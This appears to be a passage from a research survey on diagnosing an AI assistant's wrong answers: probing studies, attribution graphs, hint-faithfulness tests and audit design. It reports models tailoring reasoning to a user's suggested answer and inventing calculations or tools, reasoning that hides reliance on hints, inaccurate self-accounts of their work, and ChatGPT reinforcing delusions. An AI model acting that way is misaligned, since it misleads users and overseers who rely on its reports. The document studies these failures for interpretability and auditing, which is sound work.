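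Abbas and colleagues also compared ten methods on the same claims. Comparing the probability of the disputed word with and without the passages worked best, with an average AUROC of 0.79. Leave-one-out tests, which measure the effect of removing a passage, scored only 0.54–0.67, so they are a weak way to tell whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. The researchers do not consider even the best method accurate enough to act on. It measures whether the model could already produce the answer without the passages, but a model that could may still have taken the answer from them.

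## Evidence from inside the model and from its own account

Most of the tests so far change a model's input and look at its output. Researchers with access to the weights can also measure a model's hidden states while it answers. The hidden states may differ between an outdated answer and an invented one even when both sound equally confident. People without that access can ask the assistant where an answer came from, or read the reasoning it displays.

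### Outdated facts in a model's hidden states

Elbadry and colleagues asked six open models without search 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts. Each question names a year from 2010 to 2026. The researchers used dated lists of office-holders to sort the answers into five categories, based on the name given and whether the fact had changed since the model's cutoff. Suppose a question asks who coaches a football club in 2026. A coached the club until 2020, B coached it from 2020 to 2023, C has coached it since, and D never coached it.

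| Answer | Model with a 2022 cutoff (drifted) | Model with a 2024 cutoff (not drifted) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stale recall | Anachronism |
| B | Obsolete-current | Anachronism |
| C | Correct, but outside the five categories | Stable-correct |
| D | Confabulation | Wrong, and outside the five categories |

An obsolete-current answer was still right at the model's cutoff, so the model had no chance to learn the new one. With an anachronism, the change came before the cutoff. In the running example, "Adler" would be obsolete-current for a model with an August 2026 cutoff.

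To look for signs of drift inside the models, the researchers recorded the hidden state *h* at the start of each answer. They then trained a linear probe:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The probe multiplies each number in *h* by its weight in *w*, then adds the results and a constant *b*. The function σ converts the sum to *p*, a number between 0 and 1, and a high *p* means the fact has probably drifted. The researchers trained the probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%, so it could not succeed by memorizing particular facts.

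The probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen drifted question higher than a randomly chosen undrifted one. If two drifted questions score 0.9 and 0.6, and two undrifted ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the probe ranks three of the four drifted-undrifted pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

The probe could use the year in the question as a shortcut, because a question about 2015 cannot concern a change after a 2022 cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues therefore retrained and retested the probe on only questions about years after each model's cutoff.

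| Model | Cutoff | AUROC, all years | AUROC, later years only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Methods that look for uncertainty, inconsistency or signs of falsehood did hardly better than guessing on the later years, averaging 0.49–0.56. One reason is that models often give outdated answers confidently. A rule that flagged high-entropy answers missed 55% of the stale-recall answers. Another reason may be that these small models were usually wrong about unchanged facts too. Wrong answers about unchanged facts that fall outside the five categories made up 46–76% of answers, depending on the model. If a model does badly on both changed and unchanged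 facts, its confidence is a poor guide to whether a fact has changed. Confidence might be more useful in a stronger model that knows most of the unchanged facts.

The researchers also checked whether the drift probe was just detecting errors or uncertainty. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the cosine of the angle between two directions is 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine between the drift probe and the probes for correctness and uncertainty never exceeded 0.09 in absolute value. This is limited evidence that the probes detect different things, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. In a stronger test, the researchers removed ten directions that predicted correctness and retrained the drift probe. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.006.

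#### What the drift probe may be reading

A model's training data cannot describe a change that happened after the data ended, so the probe must be detecting something that predicts change, such as how long someone has been in office or how often the post changes hands. Stated cutoffs are approximate, however, and some models may have been trained on a few later texts. Elbadry and colleagues compared the probe with a formula based only on how often each fact had changed before the cutoff and how much time had passed since. On facts with at least one earlier change, the formula reached an AUROC of 0.71 and the probe 0.91, so the probe uses more than the rate of change.

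The probe may still rely partly on the year named in the question. According to the paper's appendix, a question counts as drifted if the person in office in that year took over after the model's cutoff, so a question about 2026 is more likely to count as drifted than one about 2023, even though both years are later than Llama 2's cutoff. The three models with the latest cutoffs, whose questions covered the fewest later years, also had the lowest scores. But the formula included the time since the cutoff and still did much worse than the probe, so the year can't explain most of the result.

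In another test, pairs of models received the same questions about facts that had changed between their cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score in 97.5–99.8% of comparisons, depending on the pair, so the questions' wording cannot fully explain the scores. But each model has its own probe, and some of the difference could come from the probes.

The drift probe could help a system decide which answers to check with a search. In a simulation where a system could check only 20% of its answers, the probe found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for the formula and 45% for entropy. The probe is less useful for explaining a known error, because someone with the list of office-holders can look up whether the fact changed.

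#### Formerly true or never true

Elbadry and colleagues trained a second probe, the provenance probe, to tell stale recall from confabulation, and it reached an AUROC of 0.89–0.99. This difference is hardly visible in the model's output. When the researchers measured how much each layer's main processing block pushed the model toward its chosen word, the pattern was almost the same for both kinds of answer, with an average correlation of 0.94.

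This test wouldn't cover "Adler", though, because the probe's training data left out obsolete-current answers. The data also included few examples for some models. Qwen2.5 gave only 18 stale-recall answers in the whole dataset, and the margin of error for its score was 0.11. Former office-holders may also be better known than the names that matched nobody on the list, so the probe might partly detect how familiar a name is.

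The models in these experiments have at most 9 billion parameters, and the main dataset covers only heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners. In an extension to 18 relations, the drift probe still averaged 0.82 on relations left out of its training. None of the models had search, so it is unknown whether either probe would work when the input also contains web pages, some of them outdated.

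### Probing for context or memory

For a live assistant, an investigator also needs to know whether a name came from the retrieved pages or from the model's weights. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to tell the two apart. They picked names from Wikipedia passages and used three prompts for each name to test whether the model could produce it without the passage.

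If the model could already give the name without the passage, the researchers removed every mention of it from the passage, so a correct answer had to come from memory. Otherwise they left the name in, so a correct answer had to come from the passage. Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence such as "The [description] is called ...". This gave 24,000–27,000 examples for each of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

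A linear probe had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "context" and "memory") of 0.91–0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94–0.96 at the end of the name. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65–0.68, so the wording alone was enough to identify some of the labels, but far from all.

The probe also worked on two other question sets without further training. On SQuAD, where a passage contains the answer, it correctly predicted "context" for 92–99.6% of questions that the models could not answer from memory. On WebQuestions, which has no passages, it correctly predicted "memory" for 95.5–99.6%.

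All these tests share a weakness. Whenever the right label was "context", the answer appeared in the input, and whenever it was "memory", the answer did not. The probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the name was present. Brink and colleagues tested this with unrelated passages that happened to contain the answer. The linear probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex probe did little better than chance at 0.54. The linear probe therefore seems to rely partly on whether the name is present, but not entirely. (The detector for harm from a user's chat history, described earlier, might rely on a similar shortcut.)

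In another of their tests, a statement in the prompt contradicted something the model knew, so they could tell from its answer which source it had followed. This is the test most like the case of an outdated page that contradicts the model's memory. The probe scored 0.77–0.81, compared with 0.64–0.76 for an earlier probe by Tighidet and colleagues. It is useful for estimating how often a system relies on memory, but too unreliable to settle the cause of a single error.

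If a cached profile and the model's weights both contain the answer "Adler", even the correct label for its source is unclear. When both sources contained the answer, the probe labeled it "context" 87.1% of the time, and the researchers had no independent way to check whether that label was right.

Using the wrong source made errors more likely. Errors were up to about 70% more common when the probe indicated that the model had relied on an irrelevant passage, and about 30% more common when the model needed the passage but seemed to rely on memory. Many errors also occurred when the model had apparently used the right source.

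### A model that worked backwards from the user's answer

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses it. For example, Elbadry and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states that separates stale-recall answers from stable-correct ones. When they removed that direction from Llama 2, none of 300 answers changed.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a method that traces the steps leading to an answer. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. The method works as follows:

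1. Train a replacement model that imitates the original but uses about 30 million "features", many of which are active only for a recognizable concept, such as Texas.
2. For one prompt, calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the final output. The result is an attribution graph.
3. Remove the weak connections and group features with similar meanings.
4. Suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

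*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language summary of its research, suggests how some hallucinations arise. It reports that the model declines to answer by default, and that features for familiar names switch this default off. The model declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an unknown person, but claimed that he played chess when the researchers artificially activated its "known answer" features. The same error can happen naturally if the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person.

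In the case most relevant to tailoring, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. The graph showed that it divided the user's 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. (It is actually about 0.755, if the angle is in radians.) The written steps then led to 4, as though the model had confirmed the user's result.

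Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made the model less likely to produce 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggested answer, the model's written reasoning consistently ended at the new number. Without a suggestion, the model guessed and claimed to have used a calculator it did not have.

#### How far one traced case reaches

This is some of the most direct published evidence of motivated reasoning in a language model. Lindsey and colleagues traced the user's number into the model's supposed calculation, then blocked that path and saw the answer change. They use "motivated reasoning" to mean that the model tailors its steps to reach the answer the user suggested. A motivated error, as defined earlier, also requires that the model gave the wrong answer because it suited the user, not because evidence was missing.

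The cosine case does not meet that second condition. The model could not calculate the answer, so the user's number was the best evidence it had, and a model that simply trusted the user would also have ended at 4. When the problem required the square root of 64, which the model could calculate, it gave the right answer whatever the user suggested. A case where the model worked out the right answer but gave the user's wrong one would be clearer evidence of a motivated error. However, trust does not explain why the model invented a calculation, and that calculation would mislead a user who wanted an independent check.

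The graph also does not show why the model used the suggestion, because the method takes the model's attention patterns as given and does not trace their causes. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features related to sycophancy or to using hints might be involved. Either is plausible, especially since deference to users and learning from other sources share some weights. Tracing the answer again with the number attributed to a textbook would show whether the same path appears when the suggestion does not come from the user.

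The researchers present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. They chose this example with a clear idea of what they would find, and the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic says understanding a graph takes a person a few hours, even for a prompt of tens of words. A live assistant's input may include thousands of words of search results, so tracing an answer like "Adler" this way would be much harder.

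### Detecting reliance on hints in many answers

Applying a probe takes much less work than building an attribution graph. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested whether a probe could find similar cases across thousands of multiple-choice questions. They gave each question to three open models (4 to 8 billion parameters), both with and without a hint that favored one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag marking the supposedly correct choice.

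They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option and "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway. Someone who sees only the hinted version may not be able to tell the two apart. They left out responses whose written reasoning mentioned the hint, then trained probes on the model's hidden states from before and after the reasoning. For comparison, they had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, read the full reasoning and judge whether the hint had caused the answer.

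Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probe did about as well as GPT-5 nano did by judging the written reasoning. After the reasoning, the probe did better for all three models, though only slightly for Llama 3.1 8B. When the "before" probe also had to identify responses that would ignore the hint, its AUROC was 0.65–0.82. A stronger model might judge the written reasoning better than GPT-5 nano did.

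In one case, the researchers also used a probe to identify the hinted option from Qwen3 8B's hidden states as it reasoned. The probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning and 95% at the end, but hardly better than chance in the middle. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it nears its answer.

These probes detect that a hint changed the answer, which is evidence that the model relied on the hint, not that it tailored its answer to please the user. Two of the three hints involved no user opinion, and the third came from an expert.

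### Asking the model where its answer came from

A model's description of its own work can be wrong even when there is nothing to hide. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the total and one that works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, an explanation it had probably learned from human writing.

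An assistant's statement about its sources could be unreliable in the same way. After answering "Adler", it might say that the name came from its search results only because they include a page that mentions him. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested what such statements depend on. They gave four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is. The models then had to say whether their answer came from "context" or "knowledge".

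The experiments use the key-value cache, where a model stores numbers for each token it has processed so that it can use them when processing later tokens. The researchers changed parts of this cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source.

In the first experiment, the researchers gave a model a document containing the sentence "The capital of France is Tokyo", and it answered "Tokyo". They then deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with one about Canada. The model could quote the new document but still attributed its answer to context. None of the four models changed its attribution after such an edit, so they were not simply comparing the answer with the text currently in the cache.

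In the second experiment, two runs of the same model both answered "Paris". One had read that Paris is the capital of France and reported "context" as its source, while the other had read a sentence about snow and reported "knowledge". The researchers copied the stored numbers for the question and answer from one run to the other without changing the document. The reported source changed to match the copied numbers every time, so it depended on a trace left while the model was answering.

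The trace is also related to which source the model uses. Afendulev and colleagues found a direction in the stored values that distinguishes runs with a supporting document from runs with an irrelevant one. Shifting the stored values of two of the models along this direction while they answered made them switch sources in 51–85% of cases, even though their instructions favored the original source.

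These results give more reason to take a model's statement seriously than the arithmetic example does, but they do not show how often such statements are accurate. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which both the answer and the statement were as expected, which was 92–100% of runs in most conditions. But they expected a model with a supporting document to say "context" even if it had known the answer and ignored the document. They leave open whether the trace records that a document with the answer was available, that the model used it, or both.

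If a retrieved profile and the model's weights both contain "Adler", an investigator needs to know which one the answer came from. Replacing the name throughout the saved pages, as in the citation experiments, is a better test than asking the model. The timing of the question could also matter, because if a product removes the search results before the user's next message and processes the conversation again, the trace from the original answer may be lost.

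### Whether written reasoning admits a hint

Some products show users the model's written reasoning, which might mention the user's mistaken belief if that belief changed the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong option. Young then checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint in the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the wrong option after a hint written in words.

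The result depended heavily on the judging method. One method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning showed that the model had relied on the hint. A second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor said", counted any match as an acknowledgment, and sent only the remaining cases to three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
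|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag gives this as the correct answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ by 43 points for the professor's opinion, which Young classes as a sycophancy hint. The models seem to have mentioned the professor almost every time but admitted relying on the opinion in only about half the cases. A mention still helps an investigator, who can then test whether the opinion affected the answer. Because the hint cites an expert, the rate may be different when the opinion is the user's own.

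How often models acknowledged the hints also varied by model, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, as judged by Claude. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but used more explicit hints and a broader standard for acknowledgment, so the increase does not show that the model had become more likely to acknowledge hints.

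In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment, but they may just have given short answers because the task was to choose one of four options. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer would miss most of the mentions.

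#### Omission and incompleteness

Reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a short text can't describe everything that influenced a model. Three small models omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed their answer. When the researchers replaced the written reasoning in such cases with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

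The researchers also had each model generate its reasoning many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was hidden in a tag, more attempts made little difference.

An investigator wants to know what caused the error, and an incomplete account can leave out the cause just as a false one can, even if Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission alone doesn't prove the written steps false. A mention in one of 16 attempts doesn't make the other 15 more informative. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) instead inserts an invented reason, such as a pretext for not naming Einstein, into a model's reasoning and checks whether the model reports that this reason influenced its answer.

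A paired belief test is therefore worth running whether or not an assistant's reasoning mentions that the user thinks Adler is still in office.

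## Combining the tests on a single wrong answer

No single test separates all the causes of a wrong answer, so an investigator has to combine several. Suppose a user asks a live assistant in December, "Who heads this government? I think it's Adler," and the assistant answers "Adler". The investigator can follow seven steps.

1. Find the current answer in a dated source and note when it changed. Berg took over in September. If the model's training data end in August, its weights cannot contain the change. If they end in November, the model may have learned of it and still give the old name.
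2. Check whether the wrong answer was ever true. "Adler" was, so stale memory remains possible. "Castel" never was, so a complete list of officeholders would exclude stale memory.
3. Save the search log, or whatever part of it the product displays, with the citations, stored memories, model name and time. Look for pages that name Adler, pages that name Berg, and queries that contain the user's mistake.
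4. Repeat the question word for word in new chats to learn how often the assistant gets it wrong.
5. Ask a neutral question with search off, then with search forced on. "Adler" with search off shows that the weights favor the old name. If a forced search produces "Berg" and the log shows no search the first time, the missing search was probably part of the cause.
6. Put the article about Berg in the model's input, first alone and then among the pages from the original search. An error with the article alone means that the model misread or rejected it. An error only among the other pages means that those pages misled the model.
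7. Keep the pages the same and change what the user claims to believe, then change any stored memories.

The first three steps take little effort and preserve evidence that may soon disappear. The test for tailoring to the user comes last because an investigator can't interpret the effect of the user's belief without first knowing how the model answers from the same pages when the prompt leaves that belief out.

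Hu and colleagues automated the third and sixth steps in a program called TREKTrace. It looks for the correct source, or an equivalent page, among the search results. If the evidence is missing, a language model judges whether the queries targeted it, which separates a bad query from a bad search. The program then has the assistant's model answer again from the correct source alone and, if that answer is correct, from the correct source mixed with the original results. It always runs both checks, so one wrong answer can receive two labels. The labels agreed closely with human judgments (Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). TREKTrace never varies the user, so it would miss an error that depends on the user's belief.

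### Keeping the product the same between runs

The later steps compare answers given at different times, and the product may have changed in between. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional ideas. It compared results from the same OpenAI model name in August and October 2025. In August, harmful behaviors such as reinforcing delusions were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as pushing back. By October, the helpful behaviors were far more common.

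An investigator who asked all the neutral questions in August and all the leading ones in October could mistake such an update for deference. Running the conditions in random order prevents this because an update then affects them all about equally.

Stored memories can also carry over from one run to the next. If the assistant saves "thinks Adler is prime minister" after the first chat, that memory can influence its answer to a neutral question in a new chat. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats to avoid this. An investigator who wants to measure the effect of memory instead of removing it has to use the product itself. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a privacy audit of five commercial assistants, automated a web browser because the companies' APIs did not include long-term memory.

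Hidden routing is harder to control. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI used a router that moved sensitive conversations to reasoning models, and outsiders could not test it at scale. A user's remark could therefore change which model answers, and the resulting change in the answer would look like deference to the user. Choosing the model by hand, where the product allows it, reduces this risk.

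An API gives more control, but its results may not match the product's. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven chatbot systems and to the closest matching API models. They used new accounts with memory off, opened a fresh browser profile for each trial, and submitted matching prompts within seconds. The API models were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. They were also slightly more consistent, with two runs of the same question either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% for the chatbots.

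Adding approximate copies of the hidden system prompts made the API models about as inconsistent as the chatbots but did not close the accuracy gap. The researchers could not confirm that the API and the chatbots used the same model version. They also kept search off as far as possible, so the gap for questions about recent news is unknown.

### When the user believes the outdated answer

The hardest case is the one above, in which the user already believes the old answer. Stale memory and deference would both produce the answer "Adler". The investigator can tell these causes apart by having the user suggest three names in separate chats: Adler, the old answer; Castel, who never held the post; and Berg, the current answer.

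The table shows what the assistant should answer if only one cause is present. The first three conditions use a neutral question, and the last three use the original pages. For the outdated page and for following the user, the table assumes that the assistant would answer "Berg" from its weights.

| Cause | Search off | Original pages | Berg article alone | User suggests Adler | User suggests Castel | User suggests Berg |
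|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale memory, no useful page | Adler | Adler | Berg | Adler | Adler | Adler |
| Stale memory that overrides pages | Adler | Adler | Adler | Adler | Adler | Adler |
| Outdated page | Berg | Adler | Berg | Adler | Adler | Adler |
| Hallucination | Never-true name | Never-true name | Berg | Never-true name | Never-true name | Never-true name |
| Following the user | Berg | Berg | Berg | Adler | Castel | Berg |

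When the user suggests Adler, every cause except hallucination predicts the same answer. Suggesting Castel distinguishes a model that follows the user from one that relies on outdated knowledge or an outdated page. The model could also hallucinate "Castel", so the investigator needs to know how often it gives that name without the suggestion. Suggesting Berg shows whether the user can correct the model, although the suggestion may only help the model recall a fact it had already learned.

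Some explanations still predict the same results. Stale memory and an outdated page predict different answers only when search is off, and if the weights also hold "Adler", they predict the same answer even then. In that case, replacing the name throughout the saved pages can help identify the source.

"Following the user" also covers both answering to please the user and ordinary trust in what the user reports. Atwell and colleagues partly separate the two by measuring the model's confidence with no stated belief, with a third party's belief, and with the user's own. The difference between the second and third measurements shows how much it matters that the belief is the user's. An audience test, which varies who will see the answer, gives further evidence about motive.

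Castel also has to be a plausible answer, because models accept plausible suggestions more often. Guo and colleagues ranked wrong options by how often a model chose them in repeated runs, and an investigator could use the same method to pick a name that was never correct. Adler will probably still be more plausible because he did hold the office, so a stronger response to "Adler" than to "Castel" is only a rough measure of outdated knowledge.

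*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a stricter rule, counting agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only if the model answers a neutral prompt correctly. Here, the investigator would supply the article about Berg, confirm that the model answers "Berg", and only then add the user's belief. This rule makes deference easier to recognize, but it leaves out cases where the model was undecided before seeing the user's belief, which may include the original error.

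### An invented example

All the counts in this example are invented. The original search returned two pages: an August profile naming Adler and a sports report that mentions "Prime Minister Berg" in passing. A neutral question returns the same pages, so the user's remark did not change the search. The developer then runs six conditions 100 times each, in random order, on one version of the model. The table shows how many answers were "Adler".

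| Input | Neutral question | User suggests Adler |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 90 | 97 |
| The two original pages | 40 | 70 |
| The original pages and an article on Berg's swearing-in | 2 | 7 |

The effects, in percentage points, are:

- Search: with a neutral question, the original pages reduce the error rate by 90 − 40 = 50 points.
- Evidence: adding the article reduces it by another 40 − 2 = 38 points.
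- The user's belief: the remark raises it by 70 − 40 = 30 points with the original pages, but only by 7 − 2 = 5 points with the article.
- Interaction: the effect of the remark is 30 − 5 = 25 points larger when the article is missing.

With 100 runs per condition, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points for the 30-point effect and 14 for the interaction. The 5-point effect could be due to chance.

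The developer also tries the other two suggestions with the original pages.

| User suggests | "Adler" | "Berg" | "Castel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 58 | 2 |
| Adler | 70 | 29 | 1 |
| Castel | 32 | 44 | 24 |
| Berg | 12 | 88 | 0 |

The number of "Castel" answers rises from 2 to 24. Neither the model's memory nor the pages can explain this increase, so the model partly follows the user. But it also answers "Adler" 40 times when the user suggests no name. The original error therefore probably had several causes: the weights favored the old name, the search missed a clear article about the new one, and the user's remark made the error more likely. To find out how much the August profile contributed, the developer would have to remove it and run the question again.

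### How many runs are enough

A single repeat says little when the answers vary. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of runs *n* needed in each of two conditions:

*n* = [*a*√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *b*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates the investigator wants to tell apart, and *p̄* is their average. The value of *a* depends on the significance level, the accepted risk of finding a difference that does not exist. At 5%, *a* is 1.96. The value of *b* depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. At 80%, *b* is 0.842. For error rates of 70% and 40%, *p̄* is 0.55:

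*n* = [1.96 × √0.495 + 0.842 × √0.45]² / 0.3² ≈ 3.78 / 0.09 ≈ 42

The investigator therefore needs about 42 runs per condition, or 84 in total. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number, so telling 70% from 55% takes about 163 runs per condition. Detecting an interaction takes about twice as many runs per condition as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because an interaction combines the uncertainty of four error rates instead of two.

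If 10% of runs fail for technical reasons, the investigator should plan for 42 / 0.9, or about 47 runs. Refusals should count as a separate outcome because they may depend on the condition.

A user who asks the same question only ten times can estimate the error rate to within about 32 percentage points at worst. That may be enough to distinguish an error that happens almost every time from a rare one, but not an error rate of 70% from one of 40%.

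### Why percentages of blame can mislead

In the invented example, 70 of 100 answers were wrong when the user suggested Adler and the model had only the original pages. Leaving out the remark reduces the errors by 30, or 43%, and adding the article reduces them by 63, or 90%. The two shares add up to 133%.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when a disease has several causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the shares of cases attributed to each exposure can add up to more than 100%, and proposes grouping cases by their combination of causes. In the example, if neither the remark nor the missing article ever prevents an error, then 25 to 30 of the 70 wrong answers required both to occur. Fixing either one would have prevented those errors, so they count toward both shares.

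If the remark accounts for 43% of the errors, it also doesn't follow that memory and search account for the other 57%. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar mistake about breast cancer, in which people took a figure of about 25% for the major risk factors to mean that 75% of the disease had no known cause.

Causes can also interact because outdated knowledge makes a model unsure. In the example, the weights point to Adler and the sports report points to Berg, so the model is nearly undecided when it reads the original pages. Guo and colleagues found in their MUSE experiments that models usually give way more often when they are unsure. The remark therefore raises the error rate by 30 points with those pages, but by only 7 with no search and 5 with the article.

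The size of an interaction also depends on how it is measured. The odds of "Adler" are the number of "Adler" answers divided by the number of other answers. With the original pages, the remark raises the odds from 40/60 to 70/30, a factor of 3.5. The factor is 3.6 with no search and 3.7 with the article. The interaction is large in percentage points but nearly disappears when measured in odds, so an investigator should publish the counts.

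Outdated knowledge does not always make a model unsure. Elbadry and colleagues' models often gave outdated answers confidently. Without search, the model in the example is also fairly consistent, answering "Adler" 90 times out of 100.

#### The cause of one particular answer

Error rates describe many runs, but the investigation began with one answer. Nobody can rerun that exact attempt without the user's remark, so the probability that the remark caused the error has only upper and lower limits. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) derives them from the error rate with the suspected cause, *p*₁, and without it, *p*₀:

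1 − *p*₀/*p*₁ ≤ probability of causation ≤ (1 − *p*₀)/*p*₁

An upper limit above 1 is capped at 1. With error rates of 70% and 40%, the probability is between 43% and 86%. It is 43% if the remark never prevents an error. If the remark sometimes prevents errors, for example by prompting the model to check the date, the probability is higher because the remark must cause more errors to produce the same overall difference.

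Here the remark makes the error 1.75 times as likely. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns that a ratio below 2 does not mean the probability of causation is below 50%. An investigator could not tell from these counts whether the remark probably caused this error.

### What users, auditors and developers can test

Outsiders cannot run many of these tests. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access includes the weights and internal activations. Outside-the-box access covers information such as training data, documentation and deployment details. The table applies these categories to one wrong answer.

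| Test | User | Outside auditor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check dated records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the search log | The part the product shows | The part the product or API shows | In full, if it kept the log |
| Repeat the question | A few times by hand | Many times, most easily through an API | Many times on a fixed version |
| Turn search on and off | If the product has a switch | Usually, through an API | Yes |
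| Supply the right passage | By pasting it into the chat | In a rebuilt search | In the original search results |
| Vary beliefs and memories | By hand | Beliefs through an API, memories in the product | Yes, with the pages fixed |
| Inspect hidden states and training data | No | For some open models | Yes |
| Causes that negative results can exclude | Stale memory, if the name was never true; a missing search, if the log shows one | Also misreading and following the user, but only for the version tested | Any of the four causes, if it can reproduce the original conditions |

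Even turning search off can be difficult. In spring 2026, Wang and colleagues could not disable it in Gemini's chat interface, so they instructed the model not to search. An investigator who relies on such an instruction should check the displayed sources for signs that the model searched anyway.

Users can supply the right passage only in their own message, which may change how much the model relies on it. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's report of a lookup tool's answer influenced most models nearly as much as the tool's answer. Pasting an article with its source and date may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a retrieved passage.

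*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access because it provides concrete evidence about the system, and that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. The differences Wang and colleagues found between APIs and chatbots suggest that this guarantee holds only if the auditor tests the product people use. For an error in a chatbot, an auditor should repeat at least the neutral and leading questions in the chatbot itself, even after running the larger experiment through an API.

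Developers can run the most informative tests, but only if they have kept the records needed to reproduce the original conditions: the model version, system prompt, stored memories, search results and routing decision from the time of the error. If a company has kept only the conversation, its investigators may have to rebuild the search much as an outside auditor would.
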